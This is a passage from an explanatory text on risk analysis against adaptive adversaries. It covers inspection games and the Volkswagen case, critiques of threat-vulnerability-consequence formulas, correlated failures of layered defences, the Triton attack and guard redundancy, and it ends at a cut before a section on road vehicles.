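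The regulator should commit to the rate and keep the dates secret. It may also want to hide how many inspections it has left. In von Stengel's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose a regulator has one inspection to use in twelve months and a company plans one violation, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4 as before. In this version, the company's gain is the regulator's loss, and inspections have no separate cost. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should inspect in the first month with probability 1/16, in the second with probability 1/15 if it has not yet inspected, and so on. Overall, each of the first eleven months has a 1/16 chance of inspection, and the last has a 5/16 chance.

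A company that violates in the first month has an expected gain of 15/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 4 = 11/16. It can also wait for the inspector to visit and violate the month after. The visit comes early enough with probability 11/16, so the expected gain is the same, but the company never gets caught. If the company waits, an analyst who measures compliance only up to the inspection will find no violations.

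### Can STAMP represent a strategic process?

People who think STPA can model a component that pursues its own goals can argue that the method needs few additions. Thomas's teaching slides on STPA (2019) treat both safety and security as control problems. On this view, deception is another cause of a wrong process model, like a stuck gauge or a lost message. Researchers have also applied the method to AI systems, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

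The Volkswagen case gives this view some support. Without knowing the company's payoffs, an analyst could have noticed that the emissions readings came from a test with a published schedule, and that the descriptions of the software came from the company that wrote it. These facts would have been reason enough to measure some cars on the road.

STAMP can also represent disagreement within the company, which the simple game treats as one player. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software in 2006, and others raised concerns about the steering-wheel check before a supervisor approved it in 2013. The disclosure in August 2015 came from an employee who disobeyed. A control structure can show the managers, the engineers and the channels between them, and an analyst might then ask how an engineer who objects could reach the regulator.

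The opposing view is that STAMP can name these scenarios but cannot predict behaviour that depends on the controls someone chooses. American law already had a name for a defeat device, and the EPA refused to certify cars that had one, so the regulators knew about the scenario. But they had no reason to think that a large company would find it worthwhile under the tests they were using. The control structure also stays the same when a fine rises from 4 to 9. In the game, the effect of that rise depends on whether the regulator has committed to an inspection rate, and nothing in an ordinary STPA analysis would lead anyone to check for that commitment.

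A defender of STAMP could reply that hazard analysis assumes the worst rather than trying to predict, so the analyst can suppose that the company will break the rules whenever it can and design the controls for that case. This works well when a good control is cheap or impossible to evade. It is less helpful to a regulator that can road-test only a few models a year, because it gives no grounds for choosing between testing rates of 5%, 20% and 50%.

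The game has serious weaknesses of its own. Its payoffs are usually guesses. At Volkswagen, a supervisor told staff in 2006 not to get caught, so someone had evidently considered the chance of detection. But the plea agreement describes no discussion of fines before April 2014, and it is unclear whether anyone had weighed them when the company first approved the software. A game also contains only the moves that its author thought of. The payoff table lists "violate" as a single move and leaves out the ways to do it, such as programming a car to check its steering wheel for signs of an emissions test.

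The second view seems right about prediction. STAMP can represent any strategic scenario an analyst thinks of, but it doesn't show which one a component would choose, or how a new control would change that choice. This matters more for deciding how to spend a limited budget on closing gaps than for finding them.

### What a combined analysis would contain

An analysis that used both would have these parts:

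1. A control structure in which the components that could gain from a hazard have goals and a model of their controller.
2. Loss scenarios from STPA, including the five above, each with the gain and the knowledge it depends on.
3. A small game for the few scenarios that matter most. It lists the moves on each side, what each side knows when it chooses, and a range for each payoff.
4. A fresh look at the component's best response to every control that the analyst proposes.

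Using ranges makes the guesswork less of a problem. Suppose a regulator thinks being caught would cost a carmaker between 2 and 9 times what it gains by cheating. The inspection rate needed to deter cheating is then between 10% and 33%, so a regulator that wants to be safe should commit to a rate slightly above one third.

In the fourth part, the analyst supposes that the regulator has introduced road tests and asks what the carmaker would do next. Its software might detect the portable equipment or recognise a fixed test route. If it could detect half of the road tests, *d* would fall to 0.5 and the safe rate would double to about 67%. Varying the routes, or borrowing cars from their owners without telling the carmaker, might be cheaper than doubling the tests. Each control may give the carmaker new moves, which the analyst adds to the second part as new loss scenarios. The analyst can reasonably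 stop when the cheapest remaining way to cheat would cost the carmaker more than complying.

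## Estimating risk when the threat can choose

The regulator in the inspection game had one company to deter, but most defenders must divide a single budget among several targets, and they need some estimate of risk to do so. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of a harmful event's probability and severity, and they often multiply the two.

Flood analysts calculate risk as Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The threat is how often a river reaches a certain flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage. For example, if the flow occurs once in 100 years, the levee fails one time in five, and the damage would be $50 million (invented figures), the risk is $100,000 a year. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces this formula to nineteenth-century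 forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Even mature assessments often have an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten. But engineers have decades of river records, and strengthening a levee does not change where rain falls.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the formula to terrorism. It defined threat as the probability of an attack, and vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. The definition has lasted, and the more than 60 articles and reports reviewed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* generally treat terrorism risk as a function of the formula's three factors.

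### Protecting one of two targets

Suppose a defender has two targets. An attack on target A succeeds half the time and costs 100 when it does. An attack on target B succeeds 60% of the time and costs 60. In the past, 80% of attacks were on A and 20% on B. The expected loss per attack is

0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 60 = 47.2

The defender can afford to reduce A's vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1. If the pattern of attacks stays the same, this lowers the expected loss by 32, to 15.2.

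Now suppose that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected loss. Before the improvement this is A, at 50. Afterwards it is B, at 36, so the benefit is 14, not 32. Most of the money was also wasted, because reducing A's vulnerability to 0.36 would have achieved the same result. At that level the attacker already has no reason to prefer A.

Suppose the defender can instead share the same total reduction of 0.4 between the targets. Lowering A to 0.2625 and B to 0.4375 makes the expected loss 26.25 at either one. The table compares the options, and adds an attacker who cares only about succeeding:

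| Attacker | No new protection | All on A | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the 80–20 pattern | 47.2 | 15.2 | 26.25 |
| Wants the greatest expected loss | 50 | 36 | 26.25 |
| Wants the best chance of success | 36 | 36 | 26.25 |

The fixed-threat formula favours putting everything on A, but this is the worse choice against both attackers who adapt. It achieves nothing against the last one, because that attacker would have chosen B anyway.

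### What the critics object to

Risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has been the formula's most persistent critic. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he argued that methods based on it can direct money to the wrong places. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), he and operations researcher Gerald Brown argued that the probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can depend on the analysis itself. They describe an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard, he will choose the third, and the ranking will be wrong because he saw it. If he instead trusts the ranking and tries the attack listed first, even a random ranking will predict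 his choice correctly.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. An attacker with no further information chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it will fail and try A instead. In that case, concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting against both saves 576,000. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula does not include.

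Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose a station is crowded on half of all days and quiet on the rest. A successful attack would cause a loss of 100 on a crowded day and 20 on a quiet one. Half of the crowded days and half of the quiet days have few guards, and an attack on those days succeeds 80% of the time instead of 20%. Average vulnerability times average consequence is 0.5 × 60, or 30. An attacker who waits for a crowded day with few guards can expect to cause a loss of 80.

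Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so that A looks like the weak point. The attackers know that some of their members are elite and others ordinary:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
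| Together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as easy for both groups. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite members usually chose it. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reached similar conclusions in two reviews. In 2008 it examined a DHS computer model of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. Experts had supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, as they would for a valve failure. The committee thought these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, not inputs. It also found mathematical errors and advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until they were corrected. DHS objected that the committee's report contained significant scientific and factual inaccuracies.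 A second committee, in 2010, was not persuaded that much had improved, and noted that the health department had declined to rely on the model's results.

The National Research Council's 2010 review was broader and slightly less critical of the formula. The council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break a problem down, but objected to multiplying them for terrorism, where each factor can affect the others. Norman Rasmussen, who led a famous study of reactor accidents, had similarly warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures would not hold for deliberate acts.

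In practice, risk calculations were often cruder than the debate about them. For its homeland-security grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess each one. Threat counted for 20% of most scores and consequence for 80%. Consequence depended mostly on population, so the agency was roughly distributing money by population. That may be a reasonable way to share out grants, but a city that protected itself well would have scored the same as one that did nothing.

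### The case for keeping probabilities

In a 2010 article that Brown and Cox were answering, Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the use of probabilities and called expected loss a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for attacks as much as for natural hazards. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack.

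There is a good deal to be said for this. A defender who refuses to estimate still has to divide the budget, and any division implies some view of where attacks will come. Experts can also give a separate estimate for each defence. In the two-target example, they might expect 80% of attacks to hit A as things stand, but only 30% once A is protected. The expected loss after protecting A would then be

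0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 36 = 28.2

which is a benefit of 19, between the 32 and the 14. The estimate need not be precise, either. Protecting A alone is better than sharing only if more than 37.5% of attacks would still hit A afterwards, so the experts only have to judge which side of that line they are on.

The National Research Council agreed that, in principle, analysts could multiply probabilities that allow for the links between the factors, but it doubted that this could capture feedback, where a choice that changes one factor then changes the others. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied more bluntly to Ezell that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. If only the attackers know about their elite members, asking experts to think like an attacker will not reveal that knowledge.

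Ezell also objected that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. Their examples also assume that both sides know the probabilities of success, which real defenders rarely do. Conditional estimates seem clearly better than fixed ones, but their accuracy is limited by how well the experts understand the attacker.

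### Working out the attacker's reply

In an attacker-defender game, the analyst calculates which attack the attacker would choose instead of asking experts how likely an attack is. The defender usually moves first and the attacker can see the result, unlike in the simplest inspection game. The analyst lists the defences that the budget allows, finds the attacker's best reply to each one, and chooses the defence for which that reply does the least harm. This calculation gives the shared protection in the two-target example.

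A longer version adds a third move, in which the operators respond to the damage, for example by rerouting electricity around a destroyed substation. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School have used such network models in more than 100 studies of power grids, water supplies, railways and other systems. These studies partly address Ezell's doubt about real problems, but they mostly calculate the worst that an attacker could do to a network and do not show that anyone will attack it.

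These games require the analyst to know what the attacker wants, but adversarial risk analysis relaxes this requirement. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume that both sides share the same knowledge. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, works out what each kind of attacker would do, and combines the answers into attack probabilities for each defence. In the two-target example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the attacker keeps to the old pattern and a 60% chance that they adapt. After the defender protects A, 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of attacks would still hit it. This is below 37.5%, so the defender should share the protection.

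When attack probabilities would be guesses, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The analyst writes down a range of probabilities that fit what is known, then picks the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case within that range. This rule is cautious, so a defender who includes every imaginable attacker may spend heavily on protection against threats that do not exist.

### Jamming a rescue helicopter

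Heinz Wipf, an air navigation consultant, tried the game-theoretic approach on rescue helicopters that fly in poor visibility with satellite signals as their only means of navigation. His chapter appears in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). The players are the crew and an attacker on the ground. Wipf leaves out the satellite operator, because upgrading or replacing satellites would cost it too much to be worthwhile. The attacker has three options:

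| Attack | What it does | Equipment cost | Knowledge needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the signal | €1,000 | Low | High |
| Meaconing | Rebroadcasts the real signal late and at higher power | €10,000 | Medium | Low |
| Spoofing | Sends a false signal | €100,000 | High | Low |

The crew can ignore the attack, climb, accelerate, or both climb and accelerate. In Wipf's payoff table, the attacker gains 1 if the crew do nothing and loses 1 if they react, whatever the attack. The game involves little strategy because reacting always beats doing nothing. The result depends entirely on whether the crew notice the attack, and Wipf puts that in a separate table.

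His estimate of the attacker's own risk is more useful. He multiplies the cost of an attack by the chance of detection, which he thinks is about a hundred times lower for meaconing and spoofing than for jamming. Counting only equipment, spoofing carries the same risk for the attacker as jamming because it costs a hundred times as much, while meaconing carries a tenth of that risk. An analyst who compared only prices would have prepared for jamming, the cheapest attack, rather than meaconing, the least risky for the attacker.

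Wipf also suggests that a safety problem has no opponent, only one person facing an indifferent nature, while a security problem has at least two players. The two-target example fits this distinction, because assuming a fixed 80–20 pattern treats the attacker as part of nature.

### Rating how hard an attack is

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Peter Ladkin would not assign a probability to an attack. He considers a flaw that can put software into a dangerous state. While nobody knows about the flaw, that state arises by chance, and engineers can estimate how often. Once someone has a way to trigger it, the frequency depends on whether anyone wants to, which can change overnight even if the equipment stays the same. For example, a protective device in a building's electrical system might malfunction once a year, but an intruder who reaches it through a smart meter could make it malfunction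 every day.

Ladkin therefore rates how few obstacles remain:

1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Someone knows about it, but there is no exploit (a working way to use it).
3. An exploit exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system.
5. The exploit is installed and only has to run.

Some attacks misuse a service that the system offers to outsiders, for example by flooding it with requests. These attacks need no installation, so their highest level is 3. The analyst combines the level with the severity of the hazard. The road-vehicle standards use a related scale of attack feasibility.

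An engineer can check many of these levels against facts, such as whether a device has any outside connection, which is better than guessing at motives. But level 1 depends on what strangers know, so if someone keeps an exploit secret, the defender will rate the flaw too low. The ratings also do not help an engineer decide how much to spend, or which of two equally severe level 4 flaws to fix first. Ladkin's argument from motives probably goes too far. Insurers can price burglary, even though it also depends on social conditions, because there are many burglars and their numbers change slowly. His argument is strongest for rare attacks by a few capable people.

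### Choosing a method and noticing a bad estimate

The choice depends mostly on what the analyst can supply:

| Method | What the analyst must supply | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack probabilities | A record of past attacks | Attackers are numerous and do not respond to the defence, as with malware sent out at random |
| Probabilities for each defence | Experts who know the likely attackers | There are few options, and the decision does not depend on small differences |
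| Attacker-defender game | The attacker's possible moves, goal and view of the defences | The defences are visible and the worst case would be intolerable |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Probabilities for the attacker's goals and beliefs | The attacker's goals are uncertain, but there is some evidence about them |
| Robust optimisation | A range of possible attack probabilities | There is little evidence, and a cautious choice is affordable |
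| Difficulty ratings | Technical facts about flaws, exploits and access | Engineers are deciding which flaws to fix before they know who might attack |

A reviewer can often detect a bad estimate without waiting for an attack. The simplest check is to add a large defence on paper and see whether the attack probabilities change. If they do not, the analyst has treated the attacker as a natural hazard that does not respond to defences.

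Too many digits in a risk estimate are another warning sign. The National Research Council's 2010 committee saw a calculation, using made-up data for Chicago, in which better security raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78. DHS's analysts called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability, but it was unclear what had fallen by 31%. The committee pointed out that a 20% error in either direction could have reversed the order of the two figures.

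High past accuracy can also be misleading. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting crises, whose developers aimed for 80% accuracy and found they could come close with a naive model that mostly repeated the recent past. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a defender most needs to know about.

Once the defence is in place, new attacks are evidence of whether attackers have changed targets. In the two-target example, the old pattern puts 20% of attacks on B. If seven of the next ten hit B, the pattern has almost certainly changed, because under the old one, seven or more would hit B less than once in a thousand times. Defenders against terrorism may never see ten attacks, and a record of few attacks can also mislead them. In 2020 Wipf wondered why attackers so seldom interfered with aviation's radio channels, but by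 about 2023 spoofing was a regular problem for airliners near conflict zones.

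## Testing whether layers of defence fail together

Most systems protect an important target with several defences in a row. Engineers often calculate the chance that all of them fail by multiplying each defence's chance of failure, as in the fault tree for Tank 912.

This calculation is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. Otherwise, the engineer has to multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. Suppose that the gauge is dead during one delivery in 100, as before, but that the switch is also dead during half of those deliveries, perhaps because the same contractor neglected both. Both are then dead during one delivery in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if they were independent.

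### Shared causes in safety engineering

A common-cause failure happens when several supposedly separate defences fail for one shared reason. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes several from American nuclear plants. At Salem, none of the breakers meant to shut down the reactor would open when the voltage dropped, because nobody had lubricated their pivots and their springs were too weak to overcome the friction. At another plant, 76 of 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to go in fully.

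Hardware faults with a shared cause often appear at different times because the units differ slightly in manufacture and use, so someone may find the first fault before the others cause harm. But identical software running on the same inputs fails in every unit at once. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida, a test happened to reveal a bug that could keep a set of redundant controllers in self-test mode when the plant needed its emergency generators.

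The simplest way to include shared causes in a calculation is the beta factor, β. This is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partners. If two identical gauges each fail with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is roughly

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.0011, about eleven times the simple product. A third identical gauge would lower it only to 0.0010, because the first term stays the same. Once there are two gauges, reducing β usually helps more than adding another.

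Engineers reduce β by separation, such as different rooms, cables and power supplies, and by diversity, the use of different kinds of equipment for the same job. A reactor may have some emergency cooling pumps that run on electricity and others that run on steam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a diverse backup wherever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, as well as manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers. Wyman and Johnson point out that diversity does not protect against a faulty specification, because if several teams write software to it, every version will have the fault.

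Engineers estimate β from failure records, or from checklists that score how well a design separates its parts. Neither method is much help in estimating β for an attack. Someone with a password that works on both gauges can disable both every time, so β equals 1 for that attack and the second gauge adds no protection against it.

### Attacks that every layer finds hard

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, passwords or staff. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show why with two intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the first detector misses a particular attack *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the second does. Assume that for any one attack the two detectors fail independently. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that the next attack is *x*, then the chance that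 both miss the next attack is

Σ *P*(*x*) *a*(*x*) *b*(*x*) = *A* × *B* + cov(*a*, *b*)

where *A* and *B* are the detectors' average miss rates. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attacks that one detector tends to miss are also the ones that the other tends to miss. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. It usually isn't, because some attacks are hard for every detector.

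Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. Half of the attacks are of a harder type, which each layer misses 19% of the time, and half are of an easier type, which each layer misses 1% of the time:

| | Harder type | Easier type | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer misses | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Two layers miss | 3.6% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Three layers miss | 0.69% | 0.0001% | 0.34% |

For two layers, adding the covariance of 0.0081 to 0.1 × 0.1 gives the 1.8% in the last column. For three, multiplying the average failure probabilities gives 0.001, but the true probability that all three fail is about 0.0034.

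An attacker who knows which type of attack is harder to stop will use only that type, and will succeed with probability 0.0069. Each layer is weaker against this attacker than it is on average. An assessor who looked only for correlation between layer failures in this attacker's attempts would find none, because all the attempts are of one type and the layers fail independently for that type.

Repetition makes the error more serious. With 100 unnoticed attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

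1 − (1 − 0.0069)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

while a designer who trusted the figure of 0.001 would expect about 10%. The word "unnoticed" matters a great deal here. If the staff recognised only one blocked attempt in 20 for what it was, and then shut the attacker out, the attacker's chance would fall to about 12%, even with unlimited attempts.

Littlewood and Strigini, like Ezell, defend using probabilities for deliberate attacks to describe what the defender does not know. They do not expect precise predictions, and the formula is mainly useful for comparing designs.

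For example, suppose one layer misses 19% of the harder type and 1% of the easier type, and a second layer has the reverse rates. Each still misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.19% of either type. These two layers do better than the three similar ones, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing the type. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity. The two best detectors in a ranking may therefore not be the best pair. A designer needs miss rates for each type of attack to find a good pair, but Littlewood and Strigini found that published tests often gave only averages.

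The assumption of independence within each type may also be wrong. Even then, a pair cannot miss more of a type than the layer that is better at catching that type, so the complementary pair can miss at most 1%. The bigger problem is that the list of types may be incomplete. An attacker may find a type that both layers miss, such as using a stolen password that opens every layer.

OscarD (2025) goes further in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, suggesting that one very secure layer can be better than many weak ones against an intelligent adversary. In the example, a single layer that missed 0.5% of the harder type would do better than all three combined. An engineer replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a good one may fail, and do not treat the extra barriers as a reason to make each one weaker. That seems fair when money is unlimited, but a team with a fixed budget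 has to choose between strengthening one layer and adding more.

### Triton

On 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, although engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong. E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh. Investigators found that intruders had altered its safety controllers with malware now called Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) calls it the first publicly reported malware to target such a safety system.

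The plant relied on its control system and operators to keep the process within normal limits. If they failed, separate safety controllers would shut equipment down automatically. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, these controllers monitored the burner management and sulphur recovery systems, where a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. Refineries normally also have relief valves and containment walls, which malware cannot reprogram.

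The control system and the safety controllers were nominally two layers, but an intruder who controls both can create a dangerous condition and prevent the response to it at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control system lets the process become dangerous once in ten years and the safety controllers fail to respond one time in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one accident in 10,000 years, but only if the two failures are independent, which they are not when an intruder causes both.

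The two layers at Petro Rabigh were connected. Jeffries and colleagues found that the owner had not properly separated the safety network, and Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the attacker reached the safety system through a control system that was partly integrated with it. The intruders had also breached the control system. The mode setting on the safety controllers was a further barrier, but like the padlock at Buncefield, it protected the plant only if someone remembered to use it. The controllers accept a new program only in "program" mode, and staff had left some of them in it. E&E News reports that the intruders compromised at least six controllers but could overwrite only those in that mode.

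The safety controllers' own checks prevented anything worse. Each controller has redundant processors that run the same program and compare results, mainly to catch hardware faults. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* and NSFOCUS's *ICS Information Security Assurance Framework 8* both report that investigators found the code in these processors had failed a validation check. The controllers then shut the process down, as their designers intended when a check fails.

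The outcome does not show that redundancy defeated the attack, because identical processors are normally a weak defence against an intruder. Whatever works on one should work on all. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, think the attacker made an error, and E&E News's sources say the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments. The more reliable lesson is probably about the controllers' default, which was to stop the plant when they could not confirm their own program, although the company lost more than a week of production.

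One controller had already tripped part of the plant in June. The manufacturer's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Analysts now consider this a missed opportunity to find the intruders. The specialists were looking for a broken unit, as people would if they assumed that every failure was random.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill report that at least one vendor has since advised customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network. They also warn that a product combining control and safety may be independent enough to survive faults but not secure enough to survive an attack.

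### Can extra guards reduce security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could backfire.

Common-cause failure is one way that redundancy can backfire. A second engine lets an aircraft survive the loss of the first, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. An insider in a guard force is the equivalent of that fire. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for the attackers (an invented figure), a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one insider, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance.

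Another of Sagan's reasons is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down despite reviews involving more than 100 people. Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. The Buncefield supervisors may have done this when they let petrol rise past the highest alarm. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that obstruct their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

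Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not like independent components, but showed how much depends on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying it by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, the results are as follows:

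| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are the best number and six are useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards soon stop helping but do no harm. Bunn thought the multiplying versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces, which experienced managers evidently don't consider useless. But no public data showed which assumption was right.

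Bunn also disputed the point about insiders. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among 20 would matter much less. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. The rule helps only if the two people are unlikely to turn traitor for the same reason. In 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a military operation against Sikh separatists, and two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her together that October. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, treats the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from her security unit as a dramatic example of misplaced confidence in loyalty.

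Simulation has not settled whether adding guards can reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-cause failure and shirking. In an earlier version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan kept supervision capacity constant as the number of guards grew, which makes trouble with insiders more likely from the start. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Sagan's warning is a good reason to check how guards affect each other, but it doesn't show that any particular plant has too many.

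### Do rare natural faults already cover attacks?

In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to a mailing list, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll (2016) suggested that people who design for extremely rare faults have already done most of the security work. He compared Murphy (natural failures) with Satan (human attackers). If a system has to keep its probability of failure at about one in ten million or lower, its designers must consider very strange faults, including natural ones that have the same effect as the worst possible attack. If an attack that affects safety would succeed, the safety claim was therefore already false.

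This is persuasive for a single component, much like Leveson's claim about intent. A braking system that stays safe whatever its wheel-speed sensor reports will also stay safe if someone spoofs that sensor.

Driscoll made one exception, for coordinated attacks on independent components. If two components each fail with probability one in 10,000, their chance of failing together is below the target, so the designer may reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who can reach both can make them fail together deliberately. Langner complains that analysts often stop once they have shown that no single failure leads to disaster, although manipulating several components at once is the logical way to defeat such a design.

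Layered defence depends on independent components, so the exception covers the attacks that layers are supposed to stop. In Triton, for example, the intruders had access to both the control system and the safety controllers. Most industrial plants also have much looser targets than one in ten million, so their designers have had less reason to consider strange faults. Driscoll's argument is a good reason to do a thorough safety analysis before adding security measures, but an assessor still has to examine the combinations.

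### Checks an assessor can run

The assessor can begin with a table that has a column for each layer and a row for everything the layers depend on. These are the rows most worth checking:

| What layers may share | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Which passwords, keys or badges work on more than one layer? | One administrator account opens the control and safety systems |
| Suppliers | Do the layers have the same maker, software library or update service? | Both layers install updates from one server |
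| Maintenance tools | Which laptop or workstation can alter more than one layer? | Engineers program both kinds of controller from the same computer |
| Information | Do the layers use the same sensor, clock or map? | The terrain warning and the navigation display use one satellite receiver |
| People | Who can change or switch off more than one layer alone? | One contractor services the gauge and the switch |

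Whenever two layers share an entry, the assessor assumes an attacker controls it, crosses out both layers and looks at what remains. If nothing remains, the design has only one layer against that attack, even if the diagram shows more. Sharing is often a recent change made to save money. SANS, which trains security specialists, notes that safety systems have become less isolated from control systems as plants have begun to share networks, workstations and instruments between them.

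The table does not show which attacks are hard for every layer to stop. To find these, the assessor can run the same attacks against each layer in a safe test environment, with the other layers switched off, and count the attacks that get past more than one layer. In the three-layer example, each layer would miss about 100 of 1,000 mixed attacks. If the layers were independent, about ten attacks would get past both layers of any pair, but the real number would be about 18. The assessor should then sort the results by type of attack and calculate the combined figure for the worst type as well as for the mix.

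Testing the whole stack at once is a poor way to confirm that attacks have a very low success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and it would take about 3,000 failures in a row to support a claim of 0.1%.

Whole-system tests are better for finding attacks that nobody had listed, provided the opponent can adapt. American nuclear plants hold exercises in which a mock force tries to break in. These have taken place about once every three years since the attacks of 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Bunn says the exercises have been enormously valuable in revealing weaknesses, but that the guards know when a test is taking place, so the tests probably miss any shirking.

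For a plant or a computer system, the assessor can give the opponent the design documents and let them change their method after each blocked attempt. The attempts are then not independent, so their success rate means little. It is more useful to record how long the first success took, which item shared between layers it relied on, and whether any defender noticed the earlier failed attempts. Once the owner has fixed the problem, the same opponent should try again, because the fix may have made another route more attractive.

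## Combining safety and security analysis for road vehicles

Carmakers analyse faults with a procedure from ISO 26262 and attacks with a separate one from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Both procedures rank what could go wrong with a function such as braking, but they can rank the same event very differently.

### The Jeep recall

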